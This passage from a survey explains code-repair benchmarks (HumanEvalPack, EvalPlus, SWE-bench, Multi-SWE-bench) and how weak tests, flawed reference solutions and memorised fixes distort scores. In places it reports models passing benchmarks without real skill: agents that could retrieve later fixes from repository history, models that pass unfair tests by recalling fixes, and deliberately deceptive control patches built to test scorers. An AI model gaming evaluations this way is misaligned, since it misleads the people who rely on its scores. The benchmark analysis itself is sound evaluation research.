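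StarCoder's training data included GitHub commits, each formatted as the code before the change, the commit message and the code after the change, with special markers between the parts. Muennighoff and colleagues used this format for repair by putting the faulty function first and the request to fix it in place of the message, so that StarCoder would continue with the changed code. Its average repair score rose from 13.4% to 30.5%, and its Python score from 8.7% to 32.7%.

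Fill-in-the-middle prompting raised StarCoder's explanation score from 0 to 16.6%. In this format, which StarCoder had learned in training, a model receives the text before and after a gap and supplies the missing part. The prompt left the gap where the docstring belongs, so that StarCoder would write a description of the function.

| StarCoder's task | Ordinary instruction | Format from its training | OctoCoder |
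|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with tests | 13.4% | 30.5% | 27.0% |
| Repair with a docstring | 32.3% | 50.1% | 48.7% |
| Explanation | 0% | 16.6% | 24.5% |

The six published scores average 32.3%. The paper gives the average as 26.5%, possibly because a later version corrected StarCoder's scores without updating the average.

When prompted in the format used in its training, StarCoder repaired slightly more bugs than OctoCoder, the version trained to follow instructions. The extra training therefore mainly made StarCoder's existing repair ability available through ordinary requests. This is useful because programmers can't be expected to know a model's training format. The explanation scores are more consistent with a real improvement in ability, although a docstring only approximates the description that the task calls for.

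The format of a repair can also affect how often a model succeeds. A separate experiment trained one version of SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to write out the whole corrected function and another to write only the changed lines, each with its line number. The second version repaired 9.9% of the Python bugs, compared with 3.8% for the first and 7.1% for SantaCoder without this training. It also did better in JavaScript and Java. Writing only the changes leaves fewer opportunities to damage working code, but it works badly when a repair adds lines, because they shift the numbers of all the lines that follow.

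### What each kind of training data adds

To train OctoCoder, Muennighoff and colleagues built CommitPack, a collection of about 58 million single-file commits in 350 programming, markup and data languages. A commit message such as "Fix rounding error" can serve as an instruction, and the changed code as the answer. They filtered the collection down to about 700,000 commits, mainly by keeping messages that begin with an imperative verb and removing automatic or uninformative ones. They trained OctoCoder on 5,000 of these commits and about 8,600 conversations from OASST, a chat dataset written by volunteers.

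WizardCoder was trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The team wanted to avoid this because OpenAI's terms forbid using such answers to develop competing models. CommitPack's commits date from 2016 or earlier, several years before HumanEval appeared, and the team found no HumanEval solutions or docstrings in the filtered set.

They trained several versions of StarCoder on different data and tested them on the Python problems:

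| Data for the extra training | Repair | Explanation | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Programming tasks generated with StarCoder | 23.6% | 0.6% | 43.0% |
| Chat dialogues | 23.1% | 34.5% | 46.4% |
| Chat dialogues and commits (OctoCoder) | 30.4% | 35.1% | 46.2% |

Adding commits to the training dialogues raised the repair score by about seven points and hardly changed the explanation and synthesis scores. GPT-4 classified around 20% of the Python commits as bug fixes, which probably explains the gain. Training only on tasks whose answer was code left the model almost unable to explain code, because it kept responding with code.

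Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *WaveCoder*, found the same pattern with the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. They trained it on about 20,000 examples of synthesis, repair, translation and explanation, then repeated the training with one task left out:

| Training data | Repair | Explanation | Synthesis (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.0% | 34.6% | 49.4% |
| All four tasks | 49.4% | 41.3% | 64.0% |
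| Without repair | 15.7% | 41.2% | 60.9% |
| Without explanation | 45.6% | 28.4% | 61.5% |

Leaving repair out of the training lowered the repair score by almost 34 points, to well below its level before training, while the explanation score stayed the same. Training on the other tasks more likely weakened the model's tendency to change faulty code than its knowledge of programming, since its synthesis score was higher than before training.

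These experiments are evidence against using a synthesis score as a general measure of coding ability. In the *WaveCoder* experiment, two models, one trained with repair examples and one without, differed by three points on synthesis but by 34 on repair.

### Did small open models overtake GPT-4?

The version of DeepSeek-Coder that Yu and colleagues trained on all four tasks scored 49.4% on repair, above GPT-4's 47.8%. Their best model reached 52.8% after training on a larger collection. They found serious leakage from HumanEval in part of this collection and removed the three examples closest to each benchmark problem before using it.

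The 1.6-point lead is too small to mean much. GPT-4's score comes from a single answer per bug, and the *WaveCoder* results mix greedy answers with averages over 20 samples. Both scores are for repair without a docstring. GPT-4 scored much higher, 80.7%, when it was given the docstring, which describes what the function should do.

The gains over StarCoder also depend on which StarCoder score is used as the baseline. Yu and colleagues trained a version of StarCoder that averaged 33.0% on repair and compared it with StarCoder's 13.4%, a gain of 19.6 points. StarCoder had already reached 30.5% with the commit format, and the gain over that score is 2.5 points.

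Some members of the MultiPL-E team tested their own models on HumanEvalPack's Python problems. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) trained DeepSeek-Coder models on commits to create EditCoder. The largest, with 33 billion parameters, repaired 53.0% of the bugs, compared with the 47.0% that Muennighoff and colleagues had reported for GPT-4.

The same paper introduced CanItEdit, a benchmark of 105 Python editing tasks, on which GPT-4 outperformed EditCoder. Each task comes with a detailed instruction and a brief one of the kind a hurried programmer might write. GPT-4 succeeded on 63.3% of the tasks with the detailed instructions and 52.0% with the brief ones, compared with 55.9% and 42.3% for EditCoder. A third of the tasks involve correcting errors, and GPT-4 also led on these, by 62.2% to 56.9%, so EditCoder's lead on HumanEvalPack doesn't extend to bug fixing in general.

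Cassano and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks' results might differ because HumanEvalPack arguably doesn't test whether a model can follow an editing instruction. Its request to fix the bugs is the same for every problem and doesn't describe what the function should do. The docstring version of the task addresses part of this objection, but the standard scores come from the version with tests.

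Published scores for the same model can also differ widely. *Can It Edit?* reports, from earlier work, that the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters repaired 44.9% of the Python bugs, while Yu and colleagues report 56.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, the figures are 19.4% and 29.2%. These gaps of 10 to 11 points are larger than EditCoder's lead over GPT-4. Differences in prompts and sampling probably explain them.

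Copying results can introduce further errors. The *Can It Edit?* paper gives OctoCoder's synthesis score as 35.1%, which is its explanation score in Python. The correct synthesis score is 46.2%.

### HumanEvalPack in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have used HumanEvalPack mainly to test methods or smaller models, not to rank the strongest systems. *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding* (Alizadeh, Belchev and colleagues, 2024) measured how much energy open models use to write functions, fix bugs, write docstrings and create tests. An extended version from 2026 covers 26 models, each at three levels of numerical precision. No model was best at all four tasks, and accuracy did not consistently rise in proportion to energy use.

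*Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) also changes the repair task. It uses summaries of the faulty code to guide the repair, hides the tests from the model and allows one attempt per bug. Scores from this set-up can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 47.8%, because GPT-4 had the tests in its prompt.

*Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (November 2026) suggests that many of the Python bugs have become easy for mid-sized open models. The study uses the planted bugs, with a larger set of tests, to examine how models can learn from their own failed repairs. It needed functions that a model repaired in at most 12 of 16 attempts. The quota of 40 functions was filled for two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but only 27 of the 164 functions qualified for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

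These models did not necessarily repair the other 137 reliably, because a function also had to meet several other conditions, including limits on its length and at least two different faulty versions for training. But the small number of suitable functions suggests that the Python bugs have limited value for measuring progress even in models of this size, which are far behind the best of 2026.

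## EvalPlus: the same answers under far more tests

The HumanEval scores in the previous sections are based on fewer than ten tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, EvalPlus, that raised the number to several hundred. The team, which is not the one behind the LeetCode study, scored 26 models on both the original benchmark and the extended version, HumanEval+. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and almost every other model's score fell too.

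### A wrong answer that passes

One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote this function, shown here with one variable renamed:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the shared elements, but the last line turns them back into a set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it still returns [2, 3] and passes that HumanEval test. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

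The result is correct only by luck, because the standard version of Python orders whole numbers in a very small set by their remainder after division by 8. This puts 2 before 3, but it also puts 8 before 1. None of HumanEval's tests for this problem exposes the mistake.

### How EvalPlus makes new tests

EvalPlus first uses ChatGPT to generate about 30 test inputs per problem. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing inputs and a request for difficult or unusual ones.

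Generating thousands of inputs this way would be slow and expensive, so a program makes the rest by altering the ones it has. The changes depend on the type of data. The program raises or lowers a number by 1, and it removes, repeats, replaces or inserts items in a list. From [6, 8, 1], for example, it could make [6, 8], [6, 7, 1] or [6, 8, 1, 8]. The program adds each valid new input to the pool and can alter it again. The target is 1,000 new inputs per problem.

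Some altered inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input conditions, such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded any input that violated them.

EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's answer on the same input and compares what they return, so nobody has to work out the expected results by hand. It also sets a time limit of four times the reference solution's running time, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. Part of the fall in scores may therefore come from correct but slow programs, such as recursive solutions to Fibonacci-style problems.

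The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (The 9.6 includes four problems with more than 100 randomly generated tests each. Without those, the average is 7.3.)

Because running so many tests takes time, the team also selected a small subset that should catch nearly as many wrong answers. They tried three selection rules, and then all three together. The sets below all include the original tests:

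| Tests added to HumanEval's own | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to run every branch of the reference solution that the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to detect the same small bugs planted in the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to reject the same wrong answers from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0% |
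| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Developers often judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that they run. In EvalPlus, a smaller set of tests chosen to preserve coverage exposed only a small share of the wrong answers that the full set caught. A set chosen from tests that had caught other models' mistakes worked almost as well on GPT-4 as the full set, which suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes.

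### How far scores fell, and who changed places

These are the pass@1 scores of seven of the models. The greedy scores use one answer per problem, and the sampled scores average 200:

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval+, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | HumanEval+, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
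| Phind-CodeLlama, 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| CodeLlama, 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| StarCoder, 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% | 32.2% | 27.8% |
| CodeGen, 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 32.2% | 27.2% |

WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama are versions of the open model CodeLlama with further training.

The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 28.9%, but these are relative reductions in pass@100, not percentage points. GPT-4's fall of 12.2 points means that 20 of the 145 answers HumanEval had accepted, or 14%, failed the larger set of tests. For ChatGPT, 16 of 120 failed, or 13%. Both rates are close to the 12% that Austin and colleagues estimated for MBPP in 2021.

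Liu and colleagues also report that stronger tests change the ranking. With greedy answers, ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval, but narrowly trailed both on HumanEval+, where it solved 104 problems, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 106 and Phind-CodeLlama 110. SantaCoder also overtook the larger InCoder, and the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna overtook the smaller InCoder, each finishing one problem ahead.

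None of these swaps appears in the sampled scores. Phind-CodeLlama was ahead of ChatGPT under both sets of tests, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind it under both. SantaCoder and Vicuna were already ahead of the InCoder models on the original tests. ChatGPT may have been at a disadvantage in the sampled comparison because the team ran it only at temperature 0.8 but used the best of four temperatures for the open models. There is strong evidence that HumanEval's weak tests inflated scores, but little evidence that they misranked models.

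### Errors in the reference solutions

The team found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, 11% of the total. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of them checks whether a date is valid. This part of it, shown with shorter variable names, should reject impossible days in the four months that have 30 days:

```python
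if m in (4, 6, 9, 11) and d < 1 or d > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true whenever the day is above 30. The function therefore rejects the 31st of every month, including December 31, 1999. Brackets around `d < 1 or d > 30` would fix the condition.

The mistake didn't lower any model's HumanEval score, because none of the original tests exposes it. But HumanEval+ takes its expected results from the reference solution, so a correct answer would have failed on every such date. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote and tested all 164 reference solutions before using them.

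MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP, has 35 times as many tests as the original. According to EvalPlus's leaderboard, the team started with 427 problems from a cleaned-up version of MBPP and kept 399 that they had verified by hand. In April 2024 they cut the set to 378 because some tests inherited from MBPP were wrong. The team estimated in the EvalPlus documentation that this update, which also improved the scoring, would raise pass@1 by about four points, so MBPP+ scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

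HumanEval+ also needed repairs after the first release. EvalPlus's release notes list corrections to the input conditions, inputs or reference solutions of nearly 20 problems.

### Stronger tests outside Python

Benchmarks that translate HumanEval's tests inherit their gaps. These include MultiPL-E, HumanEval-X and the newer HumanEval-X++ from Yuki and colleagues.

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, found a Java answer with the same flaw as ChatGPT's `common`. The task was to return the distinct numbers in a list in sorted order. CodeGen collected them in a `HashSet`, which doesn't sort them. The answer passed HumanEval-X's tests, but it returned a list of negative numbers in descending order (−1, −2, −3 and so on).

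The researchers converted the HumanEval+ tests to C++, Java and JavaScript, which raised the average from about 7 tests per problem to more than 700. They had to change 30 to 50 reference solutions in each language. They dropped between 2% and 7% of the tests because the languages can't represent the same data, such as lists that mix numbers and text.

Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, the two strongest of the six models they tested, each scored two points lower in all three languages under the new tests. These drops are smaller than most of those in Python, but the two sets can't be compared directly because the models are different and the researchers changed some prompts along with the tests. One CodeGen model's Java score rose from 13% to 14%, which couldn't happen if the same answers had only been run against more tests. The study shows that gaps in the tests exist in other languages, but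 not how much they inflate scores there.

Even a complete translation of the Python tests could miss errors specific to another language. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined the Java solutions in HumanEvalPack, all of which pass their tests. A check of programs that AI reviewers had rejected found that 28 of these solutions were faulty, many because of integer overflow or negative remainders. For example, −3 % 2 is 1 in Python but −1 in Java, so code that identifies odd numbers by a remainder of 1 works for −3 only in Python. Some of the faults are minor, since 22 of the 39 faulty programs found in Java and Python fail only at the limit of a number's range.

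Good conversions of the tests to other languages are also hard to find. *Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an earlier Java release of the HumanEval+ tests was incomplete. Some files contained comments such as "Continue writing tests here" instead of tests, and the researchers had to finish the conversion by hand.

As a result, developers often test models more strictly in Python than in other languages. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports Python results on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ but uses MultiPL-E for the other languages. In such a report, a gap between a model's Python and Java scores partly reflects the difference in tests. *SwiftEval* (2025) recommends writing new problems for each language instead, but its own Swift set has only 28 problems.

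### What more tests can't settle

EvalPlus is only as reliable as its reference solutions. Farrag found that one MBPP+ reference had the same defect as the original MBPP solution, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

Ambiguous descriptions are a harder problem. If a docstring doesn't specify what a function should return for an empty list, EvalPlus treats whatever the reference solution returns as the only correct result. Adding unusual inputs can make this worse, because those are the cases a short description is most likely to leave out. Input conditions help by excluding some of them, but they don't resolve the ambiguity when an input is valid and the description has two reasonable readings.

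*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) offers some evidence of how often this happens. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,080 solutions to HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems, and 110 of them passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Reviewers from three groups of models read the code repeatedly and raised no serious objection to 57 of the 110. Two models then judged that in 44 of those 57 cases the problem description didn't determine the expected result.

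This classification is tentative because Dong made it after seeing the results, and one of the two judges was the AI agent that had run the study. But it has some outside support, since 11 of 12 MBPP problems that another research team had listed as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory were among those with failed solutions. HumanEval scores are therefore too high, while HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores may be somewhat too low.

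### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Farrag's audit covered all 164 HumanEval reference solutions and 91 from MBPP. Seventeen of the HumanEval solutions and eight of the MBPP solutions failed the strongest public tests, which for HumanEval are still those of HumanEval+. Checking the disputed programs against their descriptions confirmed 19 defects. In eight other cases the description did not specify the correct result, and in three the tests expected the wrong one.

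Such errors also distort scores for code review. Farrag asked six recent models to review programs, explain any fault and fix it. The models rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct, but only 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels, because many of the apparent false alarms were real bugs. The corrected figure may be too low, since Farrag looked hardest for bugs in the programs the models had rejected.

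An average score can hide errors of this kind. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, audited 138 tasks they had written for a new Python benchmark. Seven reference solutions failed or contradicted their own tests, 28 tasks had tests that required behaviour the description didn't mention, and 59 had tests that accepted a wrong solution. The team repaired the tasks and rescored 1,890 stored answers. Of these, 83 changed from correct to wrong and 87 from wrong to correct, so the overall success rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

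Benchmark errors can also make models look worse than they are. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) found wrong reference answers, contradictory instructions and overly strict numerical tolerances in a scientific programming benchmark. In five subproblems, the expected values changed only because the same reference code gives different results with newer software.

Few benchmark developers check for these problems. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 85% took no steps to ensure reliable scoring, such as checking test coverage. Even tests with high coverage can miss bugs. After the CodeAssay audit, the tests ran 98.5% of the statements in the reference solutions but detected only 82.6% of the small bugs the team planted in them.

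Weak tests also affect benchmarks of tasks larger than a short function. *TestJack* (2026) examined 4,487 runs in which AI agents had passed such benchmarks, and 34.4% of the runs failed its additional tests.

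## Multi-SWE-bench: repairing real repositories in several languages

Multi-SWE-bench tests whether models can fix reported problems in real software projects in eight programming languages. It builds on SWE-bench, a Python benchmark from October 2023. SWE-bench changed the repair task from fixing a single bug in a program of a few dozen lines, as in QuixBugs, to working out from a user's report which lines to change in an entire codebase.

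### From one function to a whole repository

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub. They kept the accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the tests. An issue is a bug report or a request for a new feature, so some of the problems call for new code rather than repair. They then ran the tests with and without each developer's fix, and kept the 2,294 problems for which the fix made at least one failing test pass.

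The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project as it was before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The developers' patches change an average of 33 lines in three functions.

Multi-SWE-bench runs each patch against two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the developer's fix. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after that fix, and check whether the patch has broken anything else. An issue counts as resolved only if the patch passes both sets. The model isn't given these tests, whereas HumanEvalPack's standard repair prompt includes the tests for its planted bugs.

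### One issue, from report to patch

One of the problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the report's title, the method `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, which checks a visitor's login, shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the patch that Django accepted. It adds the two marked lines:

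```python
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
    if username is None or password is None:    # added
        return                                  # added
    try:
        user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)
```

On some sites, people log in with an email address instead of a username. `username` is then `None` at first, and the method looks for the email address in its other arguments (`kwargs`). If it found nothing there, the original code still searched the database for a user without a name. The added lines make the method stop before that search.

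A model with access to the files could search for the method's name, find it in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` and add the check. A suitable fail-to-pass test would call the method without a username and assert that it makes no database queries.

If the check came two lines earlier, the method would still skip the pointless query, but it would also reject everyone who logs in with an email address. A pass-to-pass test of such logins would catch this mistake.

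### What the score measures besides the model

A whole codebase didn't fit in the context window of the models of 2023. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a keyword search to choose files that resembled the issue text, put them in the prompt and asked the model for a patch. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues.

The search caused some of the failures. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, it found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the problems. But Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8% of problems when it received exactly the files that the developer had changed, and 5.9% when it received only the changed lines and the code around them. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens helped the search find more of the right files but lowered Claude 2's score from 1.96% to 1.22%.

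Later systems put the model inside an agent program that lets it search files, run commands, look at the results and try again. SWE-bench's website lists a score of 12.47% for one such program, SWE-agent, in March 2024. By comparison, Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79%, the best result among the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested with keyword search.

A simple agent program can score well. In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. The website's default ranking for this subset now uses mini-SWE-agent for every model, so that differences in the program don't affect the ranking. Companies often report scores with their own agent programs, and those scores reflect both the model and the program.

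The budget also affects the result. Kabir, who developed SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team, set a cost limit of $2.50 in his tests. Under a limit like this, a cheaper model can take more steps than an expensive one, though more steps don't necessarily help. In a November 2026 comparison of seven models, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) found that the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 across models, with little relation to the score.

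### Extending the task to eight languages

The first version of Multi-SWE-bench, released in April 2025, has 1,632 issues in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Sixty-eight expert annotators selected them from 2,456 candidates. The published version adds Python and has 2,132 issues. The increase of 500 equals the number of issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Each project needs an environment with the right compiler, libraries and test tools. Multi-SWE-bench uses Docker, a system that packages software with everything it needs to run. Kabir describes how much work it took to set up environments for SWE-bench Multilingual, a smaller benchmark of 300 issues in nine languages (those in Multi-SWE-bench except Python, plus PHP and Ruby). He began with the most popular repositories in each language and read their contribution guidelines and automated workflows to learn how to build and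 test them. He excluded about 30% of the repositories because they wouldn't build on his machine or took too long to build or test.

For each remaining issue, Kabir specified the installation and test commands by hand. He ran the new tests on the original code and discarded the issue if they already passed. Otherwise, he applied the developer's patch, rebuilt the project and checked that the tests passed. He also discarded issues that were too vague, that the developers had resolved differently from what the report proposed, or whose tests would reject valid solutions. The selected problems are well defined and have short fixes, with a median of 10 changed lines. The selection probably overrepresents projects that are easy to build.

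*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes another multi-language set, SWE-PolyBench, which covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript and has an automated test system.

*UTBoost* (2025) explains that SWE-bench extracts test results from each project's logs with a separate handwritten parser, 23 lines long on average. An error in a parser could change a score even if the patch and the tests were right. Jiang and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that languages such as Rust and C++ add more ways to fail, because compiling, linking and installing dependencies can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning.

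The agent programs need adapting as well. Multi-SWE-bench tested models with three of them: Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Agentless follows a fixed procedure that starts by locating the bug with a tool that analyses code structure. Kabir notes that many open-source agent programs support only Python. A low score in another language can therefore reflect the agent program's limits as well as the model's.

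### Languages or repositories?

Kabir's results show how hard it is to attribute a difference to the language. He ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in SWE-agent. The last two columns give the projects with the lowest and highest success rates, leaving out those with fewer than five issues:

| Language | Resolved | Share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 25 of 43 | 58% | Ruff, 2 of 7 | Nushell, 5 of 5 |
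| Java | 23 of 43 | 53% | Lucene, 3 of 9 | Druid, 4 of 5 |
| PHP | 21 of 43 | 49% | Carbon, 2 of 10 | Laravel, 9 of 13 |
| Ruby | 19 of 44 | 43% | RuboCop, 5 of 16 | fastlane, 5 of 7 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 15 of 43 | 35% | Babel, 0 of 5 | Vue, 3 of 5 |
| Go | 13 of 42 | 31% | Caddy, 2 of 14 | Terraform, 3 of 5 |
| C and C++ | 12 of 42 | 29% | MicroPython, 0 of 5 | Redis, 5 of 12 |

Rust had the highest share of resolved issues, although many models had done poorly in it on earlier benchmarks. With about 43 issues per language, each share has a standard error of seven or eight points, so only the largest gaps between languages are meaningful.

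Results differ as much within languages as between them. In PHP, Claude resolved 69% of the issues in Laravel, a web framework, and 20% of those in Carbon, a library for dates and times. A single project can also shift a language's score. Caddy, a web server, supplies a third of the Go issues, and without it the share of Go issues resolved would rise from 31% to 39%. More than half of the C issues come from the database Redis and its offshoot Valkey, so the C score depends heavily on one kind of software.

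Harder issues in some languages could explain part of the ranking, but Kabir had no human ratings of difficulty. He used the length of the developer's patch as a proxy and found no clear relation to the scores. Rust had the highest score even though its patches were longer on average.

Unlike MultiPL-E, these benchmarks can't use the same problem in every language, because each issue belongs to a particular project. They measure how well a system handles a sample of Go projects or PHP projects, so a different sample could change how the languages rank.

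The same caution applies to the comparison with Python. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 63% of SWE-bench Verified and 43% of SWE-bench Multilingual. Kabir takes this as a sign that models are better at Python, which is plausible, but the Python issues in Verified also come from different projects, had been public for longer and had already served as the main test for coding agents.

### Tests that reject valid patches

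OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It later examined 138 of these that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

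- In 49 problems, the tests require details of the developer's solution that a valid patch needn't share.
- In 26 problems, the tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention.
- The other seven have various faults.

An example of the first kind is an issue from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requesting diagrams that show the types of variables. The developer's patch happens to include a new function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A patch that produces correct diagrams with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

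Some tests check for more than the task description mentions. In the mathematics library SymPy, one pull request fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had found difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362. The 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the benchmark, far more than the gap in scores between most leading models.

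Giving the model more information can reduce the problem. In September 2025, Multi-SWE-bench added hints to every issue, describing the variables newly defined in the tests and the fix. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from 2025, adds requirements and specifies the names that the tests use. These additions make the tests fairer but also change the task, so Multi-SWE-bench scores with and without the hints aren't directly comparable.

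Newer benchmarks have the same fault. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), which covers less common languages, describes a task that required a program to accept a description stored as a binary, one of two text formats. Three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 did this without changing how the program handled the other format, the charlist. All three failed because the tests also required the program to convert charlists to binaries. The patches passed after the benchmark's developers corrected the tests.

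### Tests that accept wrong patches

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct, as EvalPlus showed for short functions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds that SWE-bench's tests sometimes never run part of the code that a patch affects, and sometimes run it but check too little. For instance, the misplaced check in the Django example would pass if no test covered email logins.

SWE-ABS adds tests for both. It finds the code that a patch affects and generates tests that run it, without requiring the details of the developer's solution. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. EvalPlus's method of comparing results with a reference solution is harder to apply to a repository, where two valid patches may differ in behaviour that the issue does not specify.

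ExpertCrowd-SWE checks its scoring program before evaluating any model. Nearly half of its tasks include control patches that the program must classify correctly. Some of these patches are valid alternative solutions, and others are lazy or deliberately deceptive.

### Memorised fixes

The SWE-bench projects and their fixes are public. To find out whether models had memorised the fixes, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 rounds per task. All three reproduced fixes or details of the problem descriptions for some tasks.

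Given the task's number and part of its title, GPT-5.2 recalled the Django login fix, including the check for a missing password, which the title doesn't mention. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact patch, but the model put the check before the search for an email address, where it would have broken logins by email. The answer is good evidence that GPT-5.2 had seen the fix, but the version it recalled would not have solved the problem.

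Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a different Django fix, including the line numbers, from the task's number alone. The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker because the model quoted code and a comment that the fix removes from the astronomy library Astropy. That text was already in the codebase an agent receives.

Memory can also help a model pass unfair tests. One Django problem requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

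None of this shows how much contamination raises the scores. On LeetCode, ChatGPT did far worse on problems published after its training cutoff, but the SWE-bench results show no comparable drop. With the right files in the prompt, Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the issues from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones. In Kabir's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 42% of the issues from 2021 or earlier and 46% of those from 2024. These comparisons can't rule out contamination, since the issues' difficulty may vary by year.

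An agent that can run commands may also find the answer without remembering it, because the repository's history can contain the later fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) changed the environment of SWE-bench Pro to prevent this.

### Scores in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, when the best was about 81%, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

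Scores on the older benchmark kept rising. Tech Jack Solutions lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026, so it failed 25 of the 500 problems. Even if all 25 were among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty, the model solved at least 57 faulty ones. It could have done so by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the fix, so the last few points on this benchmark are a poor measure of skill. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% with Anthropic's own agent program.

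Scores in other languages have also risen. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the February 2026 results in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Multilingual 1.0 (test)* with 75.2%, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 43% a year earlier. Multi-SWE-bench also remains in use. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports its results on Multi-SWE-bench's Java issues separately from its Python results because each benchmark has its own problems and competitors.

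Pigott's ExpertCrowd-SWE contains 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 languages. Its median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with 10 in SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that isn't statistically significant, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. These scores can't be compared with SWE-bench percentages because they include partial credit and Pigott selected the tasks because they were hard for current models.

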